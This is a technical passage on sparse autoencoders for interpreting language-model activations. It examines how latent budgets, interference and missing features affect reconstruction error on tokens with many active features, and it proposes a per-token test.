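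These estimates are more credible because they agree with the classification benchmark, but they are not precise. In layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, the overlap was almost flat over a wide range above the elbow. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend the method mainly for ruling out budgets that are clearly too low. They also suspect that no single budget suits every latent. At an L0 of 750, some latents appeared purer than at 200, while others appeared to mix more features.

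An average of 200 active features would be about the limit for sparse optimisation in a layer as wide as Gemma-2-2b's with 65,536 features, and more than ten times the limit of 17 for guaranteed linear readouts. But 200 active latents are not necessarily 200 active features, especially since a dictionary with 32,768 latents may lack many of the model's features. The figure is also consistent with the low values from 2023, because 200 features of very unequal strength can have a normalised loss of about 6.

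### How the budget rules treat a crowded token

The four common ways of limiting the number of latents respond differently when a token has unusually many active features.

A TopK SAE activates exactly *K* latents on every token, so its L0 doesn't show how many features are active. If a token has *k* > *K* active features, the SAE misses at least *k* − *K* of them.

BatchTopK keeps *K* latents per token on average over a batch. If *K* is 20 and two equally strong tokens have 10 and 30 active features, it can give them 10 and 30 latents during training. A token gets extra latents only if their values are higher than others in the batch, so a token with many weak features can still get too few. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) presents this flexibility as a way to give complex samples more latents. It reports lower reconstruction error as evidence but doesn't check whether the extra latents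 match extra features. *Priors in Time* (2025) points out that the rule implicitly treats the number of active latents on each token as an independent draw from the same distribution. This assumption fits poorly if tokens with many active features occur in runs.

After training, BatchTopK stops comparing tokens and uses one fixed threshold for all latents, so that a token's active latents don't depend on the rest of the batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

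**Learned thresholds.** A JumpReLU SAE, in the form given in *LangFIR* (2026), keeps a latent's reading unchanged if it exceeds that latent's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The number of active latents has no fixed cap, so it can rise on a crowded token, but interference also raises it. In the earlier worked example, a threshold that suits 20 active features can let through hundreds of false latents when 100 are active, so L0 can rise faster than *k*.

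The oldest rule adds the sum of the latents' strengths to the training loss, with a coefficient λ that sets its weight relative to reconstruction (*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). This penalty sets no fixed limit on L0, and it shrinks the strength of every active latent. In the sparse-optimisation problem given earlier, each of these strengths falls by λ when the directions are at right angles.

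That shrinkage can raise the error on crowded tokens even if the SAE finds every feature. For example, two activations can both have a squared size of 100, one with 4 features at strength 5 and the other with 100 features at strength 1. With λ = 0.5, each feature adds 0.25 to the squared error, which comes to 4 × 0.25 = 1 for the first activation and 100 × 0.25 = 25 for the second. The normalised errors are therefore 1% and 25%. A weaker penalty would reduce this error.

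Some newer dictionaries set *K* separately for each input, which can help only if they estimate the need correctly.

### Budget shortage and interference

An SAE can have a high error on a token with many active features because it uses too few latents or because interference makes it select the wrong ones. The following calculation separates these two causes, using the layer from the earlier worked example, with 2,304 dimensions, 65,536 features in random directions and all active strengths equal to 1. The encoder is given the true directions and keeps the *K* highest linear readings, so poor training can't contribute to the error.

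| Active features (k) | Budget (K) | Correct latents | False latents | Missed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 40 | 39 | 1 | 161 |
| 200 | 200 | 127 | 73 | 73 |
| 200 | 400 | 153 | 247 | 47 |

With 40 active features and a budget of *K* = 20, all 20 selected latents are correct, but half the features are missing, so the normalised error is about 50%. Raising *K* to 40 eliminates this error.

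With 200 active features, raising *K* no longer solves the problem. A budget of 200 is large enough to include every active feature, but interference makes more than a third of the selected latents false. Doubling the budget to 400 finds 26 more features but adds 174 false latents. At a budget of 40, almost every latent is correct because only the highest readings are selected. A small budget can therefore hide interference that appears at a larger one.

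Reconstruction error doesn't distinguish these cases, because false latents can reduce it too. A lower error after increasing *K* therefore doesn't prove that the budget was the only problem.

Nobody can fill in the columns for correct and false latents on a real model. Retraining with a larger *K* is also hard to interpret, because it changes the dictionary's directions as well as the number of latents. The earlier test of replacing the encoder with per-input inference is easier to interpret if the dictionary and *K* stay the same. If the error on crowded tokens falls, the budget can't explain the improvement. Raising *K* while keeping the dictionary and inference method fixed then shows how much error the extra latents remove, but not whether they are the right ones.

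## Identifying the tokens that carry more active features

Nobody can observe *k*, the number of simultaneously active features, on real text, so researchers have used indirect signs to identify tokens that might overload a dictionary. These signs are a late position in the text, high intrinsic dimension, complex content and high L0. All four can change for reasons unrelated to *k*.

### Position in the text

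Later tokens may have more active features. In a left-to-right language model, the activation at the second token can reflect only the first two tokens. By the thousandth token, the activation can represent the topic, the language, the speaker and much else from the preceding text.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small and models of the GPT-4 family. Later tokens were harder to reconstruct. Larger activations can't explain this, because the researchers scaled every activation to length one. They hypothesized that activations at later positions contain more features. A TopK SAE uses a fixed number of latents per token, so its error should rise if later tokens have more features.

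Their texts were only 64 tokens long. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, followed the error over 1,024 tokens, using JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. They trained separate SAEs on three kinds of activation and left out special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text. In all three cases the error rose steeply from near zero over the first few tokens, and then the curves diverged:

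- For the outputs of attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, the error kept rising but was almost flat after 100 tokens.
- For the outputs of the feed-forward block (the MLP), it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly.
- For the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, it kept rising and levelled off more gradually.

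Other models, layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity settings gave similar curves. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that attention matters most when there is a lot of earlier text to use, while MLPs do a lot of local processing, such as recognising short phrases. If the number of active features drives the error, then MLP outputs have no more active features at the thousandth token than at the tenth.

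The steep early rise may have a simpler explanation. A given word always produces the same activation when it comes first, because only the start marker precedes it. A dictionary with 131,000 latents can use one latent for each common opening word and reproduce its activation almost perfectly, however many features that activation contains. By the tenth token nearly every text is different, so this no longer works. The error could therefore rise from near zero even if *k* stayed constant.

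The choice of error measure may also contribute. Gao and colleagues scaled each activation separately, whereas Lieberum and colleagues divided all activations from one place in the model by the same constant. With a shared constant, squared error grows with position if the activations do.

Even a real increase in the number of features need not cause interference. The training loss for the SAEs in *Gemma Scope* includes a fixed penalty for every non-zero latent. With the penalty used for these curves, and an average squared activation size of 1, using a latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.001. Suppose an activation of that size has 100 equally strong features at right angles. Each accounts for 0.01 of the squared size, so giving each one a latent lowers the loss. With 2,000 such features, each accounts for only 0.0005, and the loss is lowest if the SAE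 represents none of them. A late token could have a high error because it contains many features that are too weak to justify the penalty.

Lieberum and colleagues also measured how much the reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss at each position. The results were too noisy to establish a trend, although the rise seemed slightly smaller for the first few tokens.

A better test would place the same passage after 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens of related text and compare the errors on the same words. Without such a test, position is mainly useful for separating the first few tokens from the rest. The curves give little reason to think that tokens carry more and more active features as a long text goes on, and neither study covers the much longer contexts that current models accept.

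### Intrinsic dimension

*Priors in Time* argues more directly that activations become denser as a text goes on. Its evidence is a measure of intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of activations varies. The calculation for position *t* takes three steps:

1. Take the activations at position *t* in many different texts and scale each to length one.
2. Compute the inner product of every pair and square it.
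3. Average the squares and take the reciprocal.

As a formula,

D(t) = 1 / (mean of ⟨hₐ, h_b⟩² over all pairs of different texts *a* and *b*).

If the activations spread evenly over *r* perpendicular directions, the squared inner product averages 1/r and D is *r*. If nearly all of them lie along one direction, D is close to 1.

In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, D rose steadily with position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the positions within each text, so that "position 300" held an activation from a random point in the text. D then stayed nearly constant, which shows that the rise depends on position and that the estimator alone does not produce it. But shuffling puts the same mixture of early and late activations at every position, so it would flatten D whatever caused the rise.

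The main difficulty is that D compares different texts, while *k* describes one token in one text. Suppose each text has a single active feature, drawn at random from 1,000 orthogonal features. Two texts have the same feature one time in 1,000, so D is 1,000 although *k* is 1. If every text has the same ten active features in varying proportions, *k* rises to 10 but D falls to at most 10.

D can even fall as *k* rises. If each text activates *k* of the 1,000 features at random, all at strength 1, D is 1,000 at k = 1, about 925 at k = 10 and about 92 at k = 100. With 100 active features, any two texts have about ten in common, so their activations point in similar directions. Subtracting the average activation first would remove this effect, but D would then be about 1,000 in all three cases, so it could not be used to estimate *k*.

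The derivation in *Priors in Time* is consistent with these examples. It relates D to each feature's average share of the activations' squared size across all texts. D therefore equals *k* if the same *k* features have equal shares in every text, which is unrealistic for texts on different subjects.

Greater variety between texts would explain the rise in D without any change in *k*. Many texts open in similar ways and then diverge, so activations from different texts should become less alike at later token positions. The rise is therefore weak evidence that any single token has more active features.

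### What carries over from earlier tokens

The same researchers measured how much of an activation they could rebuild from earlier activations in the same text. They subtracted the average activation, found the best weighted sum of the earlier ones, and calculated the share of the variance it explained. With 500 tokens of context, the weighted sum explained up to 80%.

Part of that figure comes from the number of vectors in the sum. In a layer 2,304 dimensions wide, 500 random vectors would explain about 500/2,304, or 22%, of an unrelated vector. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions than random vectors do, so vectors taken from the same model on unrelated text would probably explain more. The figure is therefore better compared with a baseline, which the paper plots, than with zero.

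A high figure suggests that much of an activation persists from token to token. It doesn't measure how many features persist, because a few strong ones, such as the language and topic of the text, could account for most of the variance. Persistence does make it likely that tokens with many active features occur next to each other, because neighbouring tokens share the lasting features that a passage builds up.

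*Priors in Time* also proves a result about SAEs with a budget of *K* latents. Suppose the activations lie on a smooth surface with *r* dimensions near a given point, and the SAE reconstructs them with low error. If *K* is no larger than *r*, some activations close to that point must use different sets of latents.

A circle, like the one on which some models appear to place the days of the week, shows why. It has one dimension, because a point on it can move only forwards or backwards. If only one latent can be active at a time, each latent can reproduce only the point where its direction meets the circle, so an SAE has to switch latents repeatedly as the point moves. If two can be active, a pair of latents at right angles can reproduce any point on a quarter of the circle by changing their strengths.

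Similar activations with very different active latents may therefore be another sign of a budget shortage. But the *r* in the theorem is the number of ways an activation can vary near one point, while D measures the spread of activations from unrelated texts. The paper links the two by arguing that a rise in D can push activations past the budget. This doesn't follow from the proof, because activations from a collection of texts can spread over many directions even if each activation can vary locally in only a few.

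### Removing the predictable part

If persistent features used up the budget on later tokens, handling them separately should free latents and reduce the error. *Priors in Time* comes close to testing this with Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new. An attention step builds the predictable part from the context, with no limit on the number of non-zero latents. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK step then encodes the new part.

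The researchers trained this method and several SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared their normalised errors.

| Text | TopK SAE | BatchTopK SAE | Temporal Feature Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.139 |
| Web text | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| Code | 0.154 | 0.149 | 0.152 |

The new method was clearly better only on stories, even though its predictable part accounted for about three quarters or more of the reconstruction's size on all three kinds of text. This is some evidence against the idea that persistent features use up the budget. But the comparison is indirect. The two parts competed during training, the researchers did little tuning, and averaging over positions could hide an improvement on late tokens. Reporting the same errors by position would test the idea much better.

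The method's results also varied with depth. In a layer about 81% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, the new part came to dominate instead of the predictable part. The researchers suggest that late layers discard context that could interfere with predicting the next token. If so, any build-up of features over a text may be strongest in the middle layers and may partly disappear before the final layer.

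### Complexity as a rule for setting the budget

Complex text may activate more features than simple text. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) builds this idea into an SAE that sets *K* separately for each input.

They had GPT-4.1-mini score passages from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax, conceptual density and specialist content. They then trained a linear probe to predict the score from a language model's activation at the last token of the passage. On Pythia-70M, a small model, the predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the scores and a typical error of 1.4 points. More flexible predictors did about equally well, which supports the claim that a linear readout can recover much of the score.

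The SAE converts the predicted score *c* into a budget:

K = K_min + (K_max − K_min) / (1 + e^(−s(u − ½))), where u = (c − c_min)/(c_max − c_min).

Here *u* is the score rescaled from 0 to 1, and *s* sets how steeply the budget rises. The stated minimum and maximum for *K* are 20 and 320.

Yao and colleagues report that complex passages received more latents and present this as validation. But *K* rises with *c* by design, so the result shows only that the probe predicts the scores reasonably well. The same pattern would appear even if complex and simple passages had equal numbers of active features. The reported counts also run from 103 to 394, which exceeds the stated maximum of 320.

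A better argument for the method is that it had lower reconstruction error than TopK and other SAEs at similar average L0. This could be because complex passages need more latents, or because of other differences in training, such as the extra penalties and the final stage that tunes the probe and SAE together. Shuffling the complexity scores among the passages would separate these explanations, because the range of budgets and the training procedure would stay the same. If the advantage disappeared, it would have come from matching the budgets to the passages' complexity.

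A passage's score is also a coarse way to find tokens with many active features. A difficult legal paragraph contains many commas and words like "the", and one score for the paragraph can't distinguish them from its technical terms. The SAE trains only on the final token of each passage, so it learns nothing about variation within the passage.

A text's complexity may not explain its reconstruction error. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much their SAEs' reconstructions raised the model's loss on different kinds of text. The SAEs did best on mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, which contains European Parliament proceedings in many languages. They suggest that the mathematics was easy because it was formulaic, and that Europarl was hard because the SAEs were trained mostly on English. A text that looks complex to a reader can therefore be easy for a dictionary trained on many similar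 examples.

### Learning the budget without complexity scores

*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) is trained to set *K* for each input without using complexity scores, so a link between its *K* and complexity would be better evidence than the one in *AdaptiveK*.

Their method works as follows:

1. A small network reads the activation and predicts a budget between zero and a fixed maximum.
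2. During most of training, each latent receives a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to the predicted budget. These gradual weights let training adjust the budget smoothly.
3. A penalty grows when the average budget approaches or exceeds a target, so the network has to spend latents where they reduce the error most.
4. Late in training, the budget network stops changing and the SAE switches to keeping a whole number of latents. Otherwise it could hide information in latents with tiny weights.

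Images with one object on a plain background tended to receive small budgets, and images with several objects or writing received large ones. For text, the researchers say the budget grew with the context and knowledge needed to understand a sentence. They support these claims with examples, many of them from the extremes, rather than a measured correlation between budget and complexity.

Covering parts of a complex image with black rectangles lowered its learned budget, but blurring the image or filling those parts with background lowered it more. The network seems to treat the rectangles' sharp edges as information, so the budget depends on more than the number of things in the picture.

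Comparing reconstruction quality gives a rough check on whether the learned budgets are useful. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents, the results at the two smallest targets were:

| Target | SAE | Average L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | TopK | 20.0 | 82.8% |
| 20 | BatchTopK | 19.5 | 83.1% |
| 20 | SoftSAE | 18.0 | 82.1% |
| 40 | TopK | 40.0 | 85.7% |
| 40 | BatchTopK | 38.3 | 85.7% |
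| 40 | SoftSAE | 36.7 | 84.6% |

SoftSAE used fewer latents than TopK, which explains part of its deficit. Judging from how TopK improves between 20 and 40 latents, the lower L0 should account for about 0.4 percentage points of the deficit at each target. SoftSAE would still be slightly behind after correcting for this.

The gain from BatchTopK was at most 0.3 percentage points. A flexible budget should have helped a lot if tokens differed greatly in the number of latents they needed. In the earlier example, where one token has 10 active features and another has 30, a TopK SAE with a budget of 20 misses a third of the second token's features, while BatchTopK can cover them all at the same average L0.

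The gain may be this small because tokens differ little in *k*, because the methods fail to identify the tokens with many active features, or because the features that TopK leaves out are so weak that recovering them barely changes the error. The last possibility is important because all these methods learn from squared error. Each extra latent reduces the squared error by 4 on a token with 30 features at strength 2, but by only 1 on a token with 100 features at strength 1. If the two tokens compete for a limited budget, the extra latent goes to the one with fewer active features.

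### Sharing latents across a batch

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, treats the budget as a fixed number of matches between tokens and latents in a batch. The goal is to choose the matches that most reduce the total error. An exact solution would be too slow, so Ayonrinde assumes that the matches with the highest readings reduce it most.

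Mutual Choice applies this rule to the whole batch at once, much like BatchTopK. Feature Choice gives each latent its own quota of tokens and lets it fire on those where its reading is highest. More common latents get larger quotas, following a curve that Ayonrinde fitted to the firing rates of existing SAEs. In tests on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small with 64-token contexts, both methods preserved the model's predictions better than TopK at the same sparsity.

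Both methods let a difficult token use more latents, but "difficult" here means hard to reconstruct. In Feature Choice, the count at a token also depends on the other tokens in the batch. Suppose a latent that detects French has a quota of ten tokens. It misses five tokens in a batch with 15 French tokens, and has to fire on six tokens that aren't French in a batch with only four. A token's L0 can therefore change between batches even though its activation, and so its *k*, stays the same.

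### What a high L0 can show

L0 is the easiest indicator to measure, at least in SAEs with thresholds, where it varies from token to token. But false readings caused by interference also raise L0.

A larger activation can raise L0, the number of latents that fire, even when no more features are active. Suppose three features produce readings of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and each latent has a threshold of 0.5, so only one latent fires. If the activation doubles in size, the readings become 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2, and all three fire, although the features are the same. L0 should therefore be compared between tokens with activations of similar size.

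Some latents in the SAEs of Gao and colleagues make L0 hard to interpret. In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the two most active latents both tracked position. One fired on about 40% of tokens, increasingly towards the end of the context, and the other on about 35%, increasingly towards the beginning. A third latent marked the first token, where it usually had a value of about 14.7. It also fired weakly on many later tokens, so it was active on about 30% of tokens in total. Gao and colleagues could find no meaning in these weak activations and suspect they are interference from the first-token direction.

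Some of the most active latents also had a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. The researchers suspect that the partner cancels the original's false readings. If so, each false reading raises L0 by two without adding a feature. The two position latents and the first-token latent together add about one latent per token on average, which is small compared with typical budgets of 32 or more. But their contribution varies with position, so it could create a weak trend in L0 unrelated to content.

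L0 can also undercount the features most likely to accumulate. *Priors in Time* split activations into parts that change slowly and quickly over a text, then compared each part with the latents of ordinary SAEs. TopK latents had a similarity of 0.54 to the fast part and 0.35 to the slow part, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an SAE represents lasting context poorly, its L0 could stay steady while the number of active context features grows.

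Training several dictionaries from different random seeds can show whether they give high counts to the same tokens. If they don't, the counts mostly reflect the dictionaries rather than the tokens. Agreement would be more encouraging, but activation size could still affect all the dictionaries in the same way.

The most direct approach is to change the number of features deliberately, as Stępień and colleagues did when they simplified images. With text, a researcher could keep a final sentence such as "The doctor sat down" and vary what comes before it. One version would say that the doctor is French, tired and late for a flight, while another would use the same number of tokens to describe the weather. Probes trained on other examples could check which of these properties the model represents at the word "doctor". The total *k* would still be unknown, since the description of the weather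 might activate other features, but the researcher would know at least some of the active features on each pair of matched tokens. Comparing L0 across many such pairs would show whether L0 rises when the model represents more of the known properties.

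## Testing whether reconstruction error rises with per-token L0

If dense text overloads a dictionary, the dictionary's error should be higher on tokens with more active features. Nobody can observe that number, *k*, on real text, so the practical test is to compare normalised error with per-token L0. A rise alone would be hard to interpret because missing features, interference and a small budget all add error as *k* grows, though at different rates. L0 also doesn't always grow with *k*.

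### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below come from a simplified calculation, not from published measurements. In the calculation, the layer has 2,304 dimensions, the feature directions are random, and every active feature has strength 1. The encoder is given the set of active features, so it never picks a wrong latent. With *k* active features, the squared length of the activation averages *k*, so the normalised error is the squared error divided by *k*.

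Suppose the dictionary lacks 20% of the model's features. The reconstruction of a token with *k* active features then omits about 0.2*k* of them, and each missing feature adds 1 to the squared error. The squared error grows with *k*, but the normalised error stays at 20%. Normalised error also stays constant as *k* grows when the dictionary's directions are inaccurate, as calculated earlier.

Now suppose the dictionary is complete but the encoder estimates each strength with a linear readout. Interference gives each estimate an error with variance (k − 1)/d. Summed over *k* features and divided by *k*, this is a normalised error of (k − 1)/d in the strengths, or about 0.04 at k = 100 and 0.17 at k = 400. The reconstruction error is slightly larger, because the errors in the strengths depend on the same overlaps that affect the sum of the directions:

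normalised error ≈ (k − 1)/d + (k − 1)(k − 2)/d².

Limiting the number of latents the SAE can use per token has a much stronger effect. If the strengths are exact but the SAE can use only *K* latents, the error is zero up to k = K and then rises as 1 − K/k.

| Active features (k) | 20% of features missing | Linear readouts | Budget of K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 50 | 20% | 2.2% | 0% |
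| 100 | 20% | 4.5% | 36% |
| 200 | 20% | 9.4% | 68% |
| 400 | 20% | 20.3% | 84% |

Least squares can separate these cases by recalculating the latents' strengths to fit the activation as closely as possible. This removes the whole error if the encoder has picked the right latents and only their strengths are wrong, but it can't restore a feature that the dictionary lacks or that the budget left out.

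Real SAEs depart from these assumptions, which changes the curves. An encoder that has to choose its latents will sometimes choose wrongly, which adds to the error from interference. A trained encoder can also cancel some of the interference with separate readout vectors. The budget curve is probably too steep, because trained SAEs reduce their error under a small budget by blending features, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found. A real shortage could therefore appear as a gentle rise with no visible bend at *K*.

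The assumption most likely to mislead is that the dictionary lacks the same share of features on every token. Suppose each token has about 20 common features, all in the dictionary, and any others are rare and missing from it. The normalised error is then zero at k = 20 and 50% at k = 40, even with no interference or budget shortage.

### Why L0 can point the wrong way

A TopK SAE can't be used for this test, because its L0 is the same on every token. L0 varies in a JumpReLU or BatchTopK SAE, but it can exaggerate or even reverse differences in *k*, the number of simultaneously active features.

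False positives make L0 exaggerate differences in the number of active features, *k*. In the earlier worked example with a cut-off of 0.5, L0 is about 20 when 20 features are active and about 640 when 100 are. L0 rises about 32-fold while *k* rises fivefold, so a plot of error against L0 would look much flatter than a plot against *k*.

If features are missing from the SAE's dictionary, a token with more active features can have a lower L0. Suppose one token has 40 active features and the dictionary has 36 of them, while another has 60 and the dictionary has only 18. If the SAE detects every feature it can, the first token has an L0 of 36 and an error of 10%, and the second has an L0 of 18 and an error of 70%. Text in a language that was rare in the SAE's training data could produce this pattern. Even if every token had *k* = 40 active features, the error would be 1 − L0/40, so it would fall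 as L0 rose.

Some non-zero latents also contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE that carries latents over from earlier tokens. It adds about 20 new activations per token, and the carried-over latents raise the total number of non-zero latents above that. When the researchers kept only the largest latents at each token, using the same number for every SAE, it reconstructed as well as ordinary SAEs. Most of its non-zero latents were small remnants of earlier activations.

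One remedy is to weight latents by their strength and use the effective count

(Σ zᵢ)² / Σ zᵢ²,

which equals L0 when all the active latents are equally strong. With 20 latents at strength 1 and 100 at strength 0.02, L0 is 120 and the effective count is about 24. This measure also discounts real features that happen to be weak, so it's best to report both.

Dictionaries with a higher average L0 usually reconstruct better, but within any one dictionary, error could still rise or fall with per-token L0. Delisle and Tan tested two public SAEs with about 16,000 latents each on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The one with an average L0 of 42 left 24.5% of the variance unexplained, and the one with an average of 82 left 20.6%. The relation between L0 and error across dictionaries can also become meaningless at the extreme. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct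 every activation perfectly with a single latent, by having one for every direction.

There is also no single average L0 at which a dictionary's counts become trustworthy. Shi and colleagues describe an audit on synthetic data in which the directions were most accurate at one L0 and the latents fired most accurately at another.

### Splitting the error into two parts

Gao and colleagues had found that reconstruction error seems to level off above zero as SAEs get larger. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this remaining error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They discarded the first 200 positions of every text because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them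 on the rest.

They found the matrix *B* that best predicts the error vector from the activation, and split the error into two parts:

h − ĥ = Bh + r.

They call *Bh* the linear error and the remainder *r* the nonlinear error. *B* explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. Shrinkage accounts for little of this. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations, compared with nearly 1 for pure shrinkage.

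The split is useful because it should separate different kinds of error. If the dictionary lacks a feature whose direction is nearly orthogonal to the others, the missing piece is close to the projection of *h* onto that direction, which is a linear function of *h*. Errors that the SAE introduces, by estimating strengths incorrectly or by thresholding latents, are mostly nonlinear, so interference in the encoder should appear mainly in *r*.

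Engels and colleagues checked this reading on activations whose contents they knew. They used an SAE's reconstructions as inputs, removed some of its latents, and added noise to either the input or the SAE's output. Their estimate of the introduced error correlated with the output noise at 0.90 and with the input noise at only 0.14. But a similar test failed, even with no noise, on sums of about 100 active directions from a set of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. The interpretation therefore depends on structure in real dictionaries that random directions lack.

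In the middle layers, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a given average L0. The same pattern appeared on individual tokens in a small sample. In other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat with dictionary size, though there were few SAEs to compare. This fits the idea that larger dictionaries capture features that smaller ones miss but still introduce the same errors.

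An SAE trained on the linear part of the error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for one trained on the nonlinear part. The first SAE's latents also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. But both parts of the error raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size.

A higher average L0 reduced the nonlinear error. Too small a budget of active features would explain this, because a larger budget leaves out fewer features. Interference explains it less easily, because a more permissive encoder also produces more false readings.

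Engels and colleagues also tested the encoder directly. They kept the dictionaries of SAEs with an average L0 of about 60 but replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, a per-input method that adds latents one at a time. For each token, they used the same number of latents as the SAE had. The unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. If interference in the one-step encoder caused most of the nonlinear error, a better choice of latents should have reduced it.

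This result is some of the best evidence against attributing the error to the encoder, but it averages over all tokens. Suppose 5% of tokens are crowded and gradient pursuit removes 40% of their error. If those tokens account for 10% of the total error, the total falls by only 4%. Inaccurate directions could also have limited the improvement.

### How well L0 predicts the size of the error

Engels and colleagues also predicted the size of the error on each token. In most layers, a linear probe on the full activation explained between 80% and 95% of the variance in the squared error, though it did worse in the first and last few layers. The errors of a small SAE, multiplied by a constant, also predicted those of a larger one well, so the same tokens tend to be hard to reconstruct for SAEs of different sizes. This pattern would appear if those tokens had many active features or if they had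 large activations.

For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, they predicted the size of the error separately from L0, the token's identity, the size of the activation and the model's loss on the token. These simpler predictors all did much worse than the full activation, except that token identity did best in the first few layers. None of the predictors was the number of active features, which can differ from the number of active latents that L0 counts.

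This result says less about overload than it might seem to:

- They predicted the raw size of the error. The interference prediction concerns the normalised error, and a raw error can grow with *k* simply because more features are missing.
- L0 is a single number, while the full activation in this model has 3,584, so the activation had a large advantage.
- The share of variance explained doesn't show whether error rose or fell with L0.
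- They tested each predictor alone. L0 could still matter among tokens of similar size and frequency.

The activation probe's success doesn't show that it was reading *k* either. If 65,536 independent, equally common features had random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best linear probe would explain only about d/m, or 3.5%, of the variance in *k*. A probe that explains 80% or more must rely on broader patterns, such as groups of features that occur together. It could also rely on token frequency and position. Delisle and Tan found that linear readouts of Gemma-2-9B's activations explained 94% of the variance in log token frequency and 97% of the variance in position. Engels and colleagues excluded the earliest positions but didn't control for token frequency.

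None of the studies described so far includes the direct test, a plot of normalised error against per-token L0 with activation size, token frequency and position held fixed.

### Activation size, first tokens and frequency

A few tokens with massive activations can badly distort a plot of reconstruction error against per-token L0. Delisle and Tan separated these tokens from ordinary ones in three models, using TopK SAEs with a budget of 64 active latents, and counted how many latents helped reconstruct the single dominant direction. They also trained SAEs with that direction removed from the input and added back to the output, a method they call bypass.

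| Model | Tokens | Latents aligned with the dominant direction | Squared error outside it, ordinary SAE | Squared error outside it, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Large (1.4%) | 63.1 | 247 | 106 |
| GPT-2 | Other | 2.9 | 576 | 565 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Large (1.9%) | 63.2 | 21,004 | 2,506 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Other | 26.9 | 1,167 | 989 |

On the large tokens, nearly the whole budget went to one direction. Bypassing that direction cut the remaining error by 57% in GPT-2 and 88% in Qwen. Most of the average improvement remained when Delisle and Tan counted the bypassed direction towards the 64 latents. So a single strong direction causes the budget shortage on these tokens, which need not have many active features.

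Their large size still makes their normalised error tiny, less than 0.05% in GPT-2. In an SAE with a variable L0, tokens like these could have many active latents and almost no normalised error, so a small group of them could make the error seem to fall as L0 rises.

Leaving out the first token of each text solves this problem in only some models. It cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-1.4B the share fell only from 96% to 92%, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed above 99%. In Gemma-2-2B, Delisle and Tan had to exclude special tokens as well, which cut the share from 77% to 15%.

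A limit on activation size works more generally. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, removing the 0.8% of tokens whose activations were more than five times the median size cut the dominant direction's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. The public SAEs for that model were trained without extreme activations. One of them had an error of 24% with the filter and 102% without it, which is worse than always predicting the average activation. Researchers should therefore test an SAE with the same kind of filter that its developers used in training.

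Token frequency is harder to separate from activation size. In Pythia-1.4B, the coefficient of the dominant direction was almost perfectly correlated with activation size, and the coefficient's distance from its average had a rank correlation of about 0.55 with token frequency, even at positions after the first. An SAE is also trained on common tokens often enough to reconstruct them well, while rare tokens are more likely to involve features it lacks. Error also rises over the early positions, as described above. A relation between error and L0 is therefore hard to interpret unless activation size, token frequency and position are held roughly constant.

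### A per-token test

The following procedure combines these precautions with the tests developed for synthetic data.

1. Choose an SAE whose L0 varies, such as a JumpReLU SAE, or a BatchTopK SAE with its fixed threshold. Use one place in the model at a time. Lieberum and colleagues note that a large error in the output of one attention or MLP layer may be a small error in the residual stream, so results from different places aren't comparable.

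2. Run the SAE on new text. Exclude first tokens, special tokens and extremely large activations. If one direction still dominates, measure the error outside it:

   e = ‖Q(h − ĥ)‖² / ‖Q(h − h̄)‖²,

   where *h̄* is the average activation and *Q* removes the dominant direction.

3. Group the remaining tokens by position, activation size and token frequency. Within each group, plot the average of *e* against L0 and against the effective count. Neighbouring tokens share much of their content, so estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole texts.

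4. Keep the latents that the encoder chose and refit their strengths by least squares, allowing no negative strengths. This shows how much of the error comes from wrong strengths.

5. Choose the latents afresh with per-input inference. Keep the dictionary, and keep the number of latents at each token equal to its original L0, as Engels and colleagues did. This shows whether a better choice of latents lowers the error.

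6. Let per-input inference use more latents, for example half as many again at each token. Compare the improvement on tokens with low and high L0.

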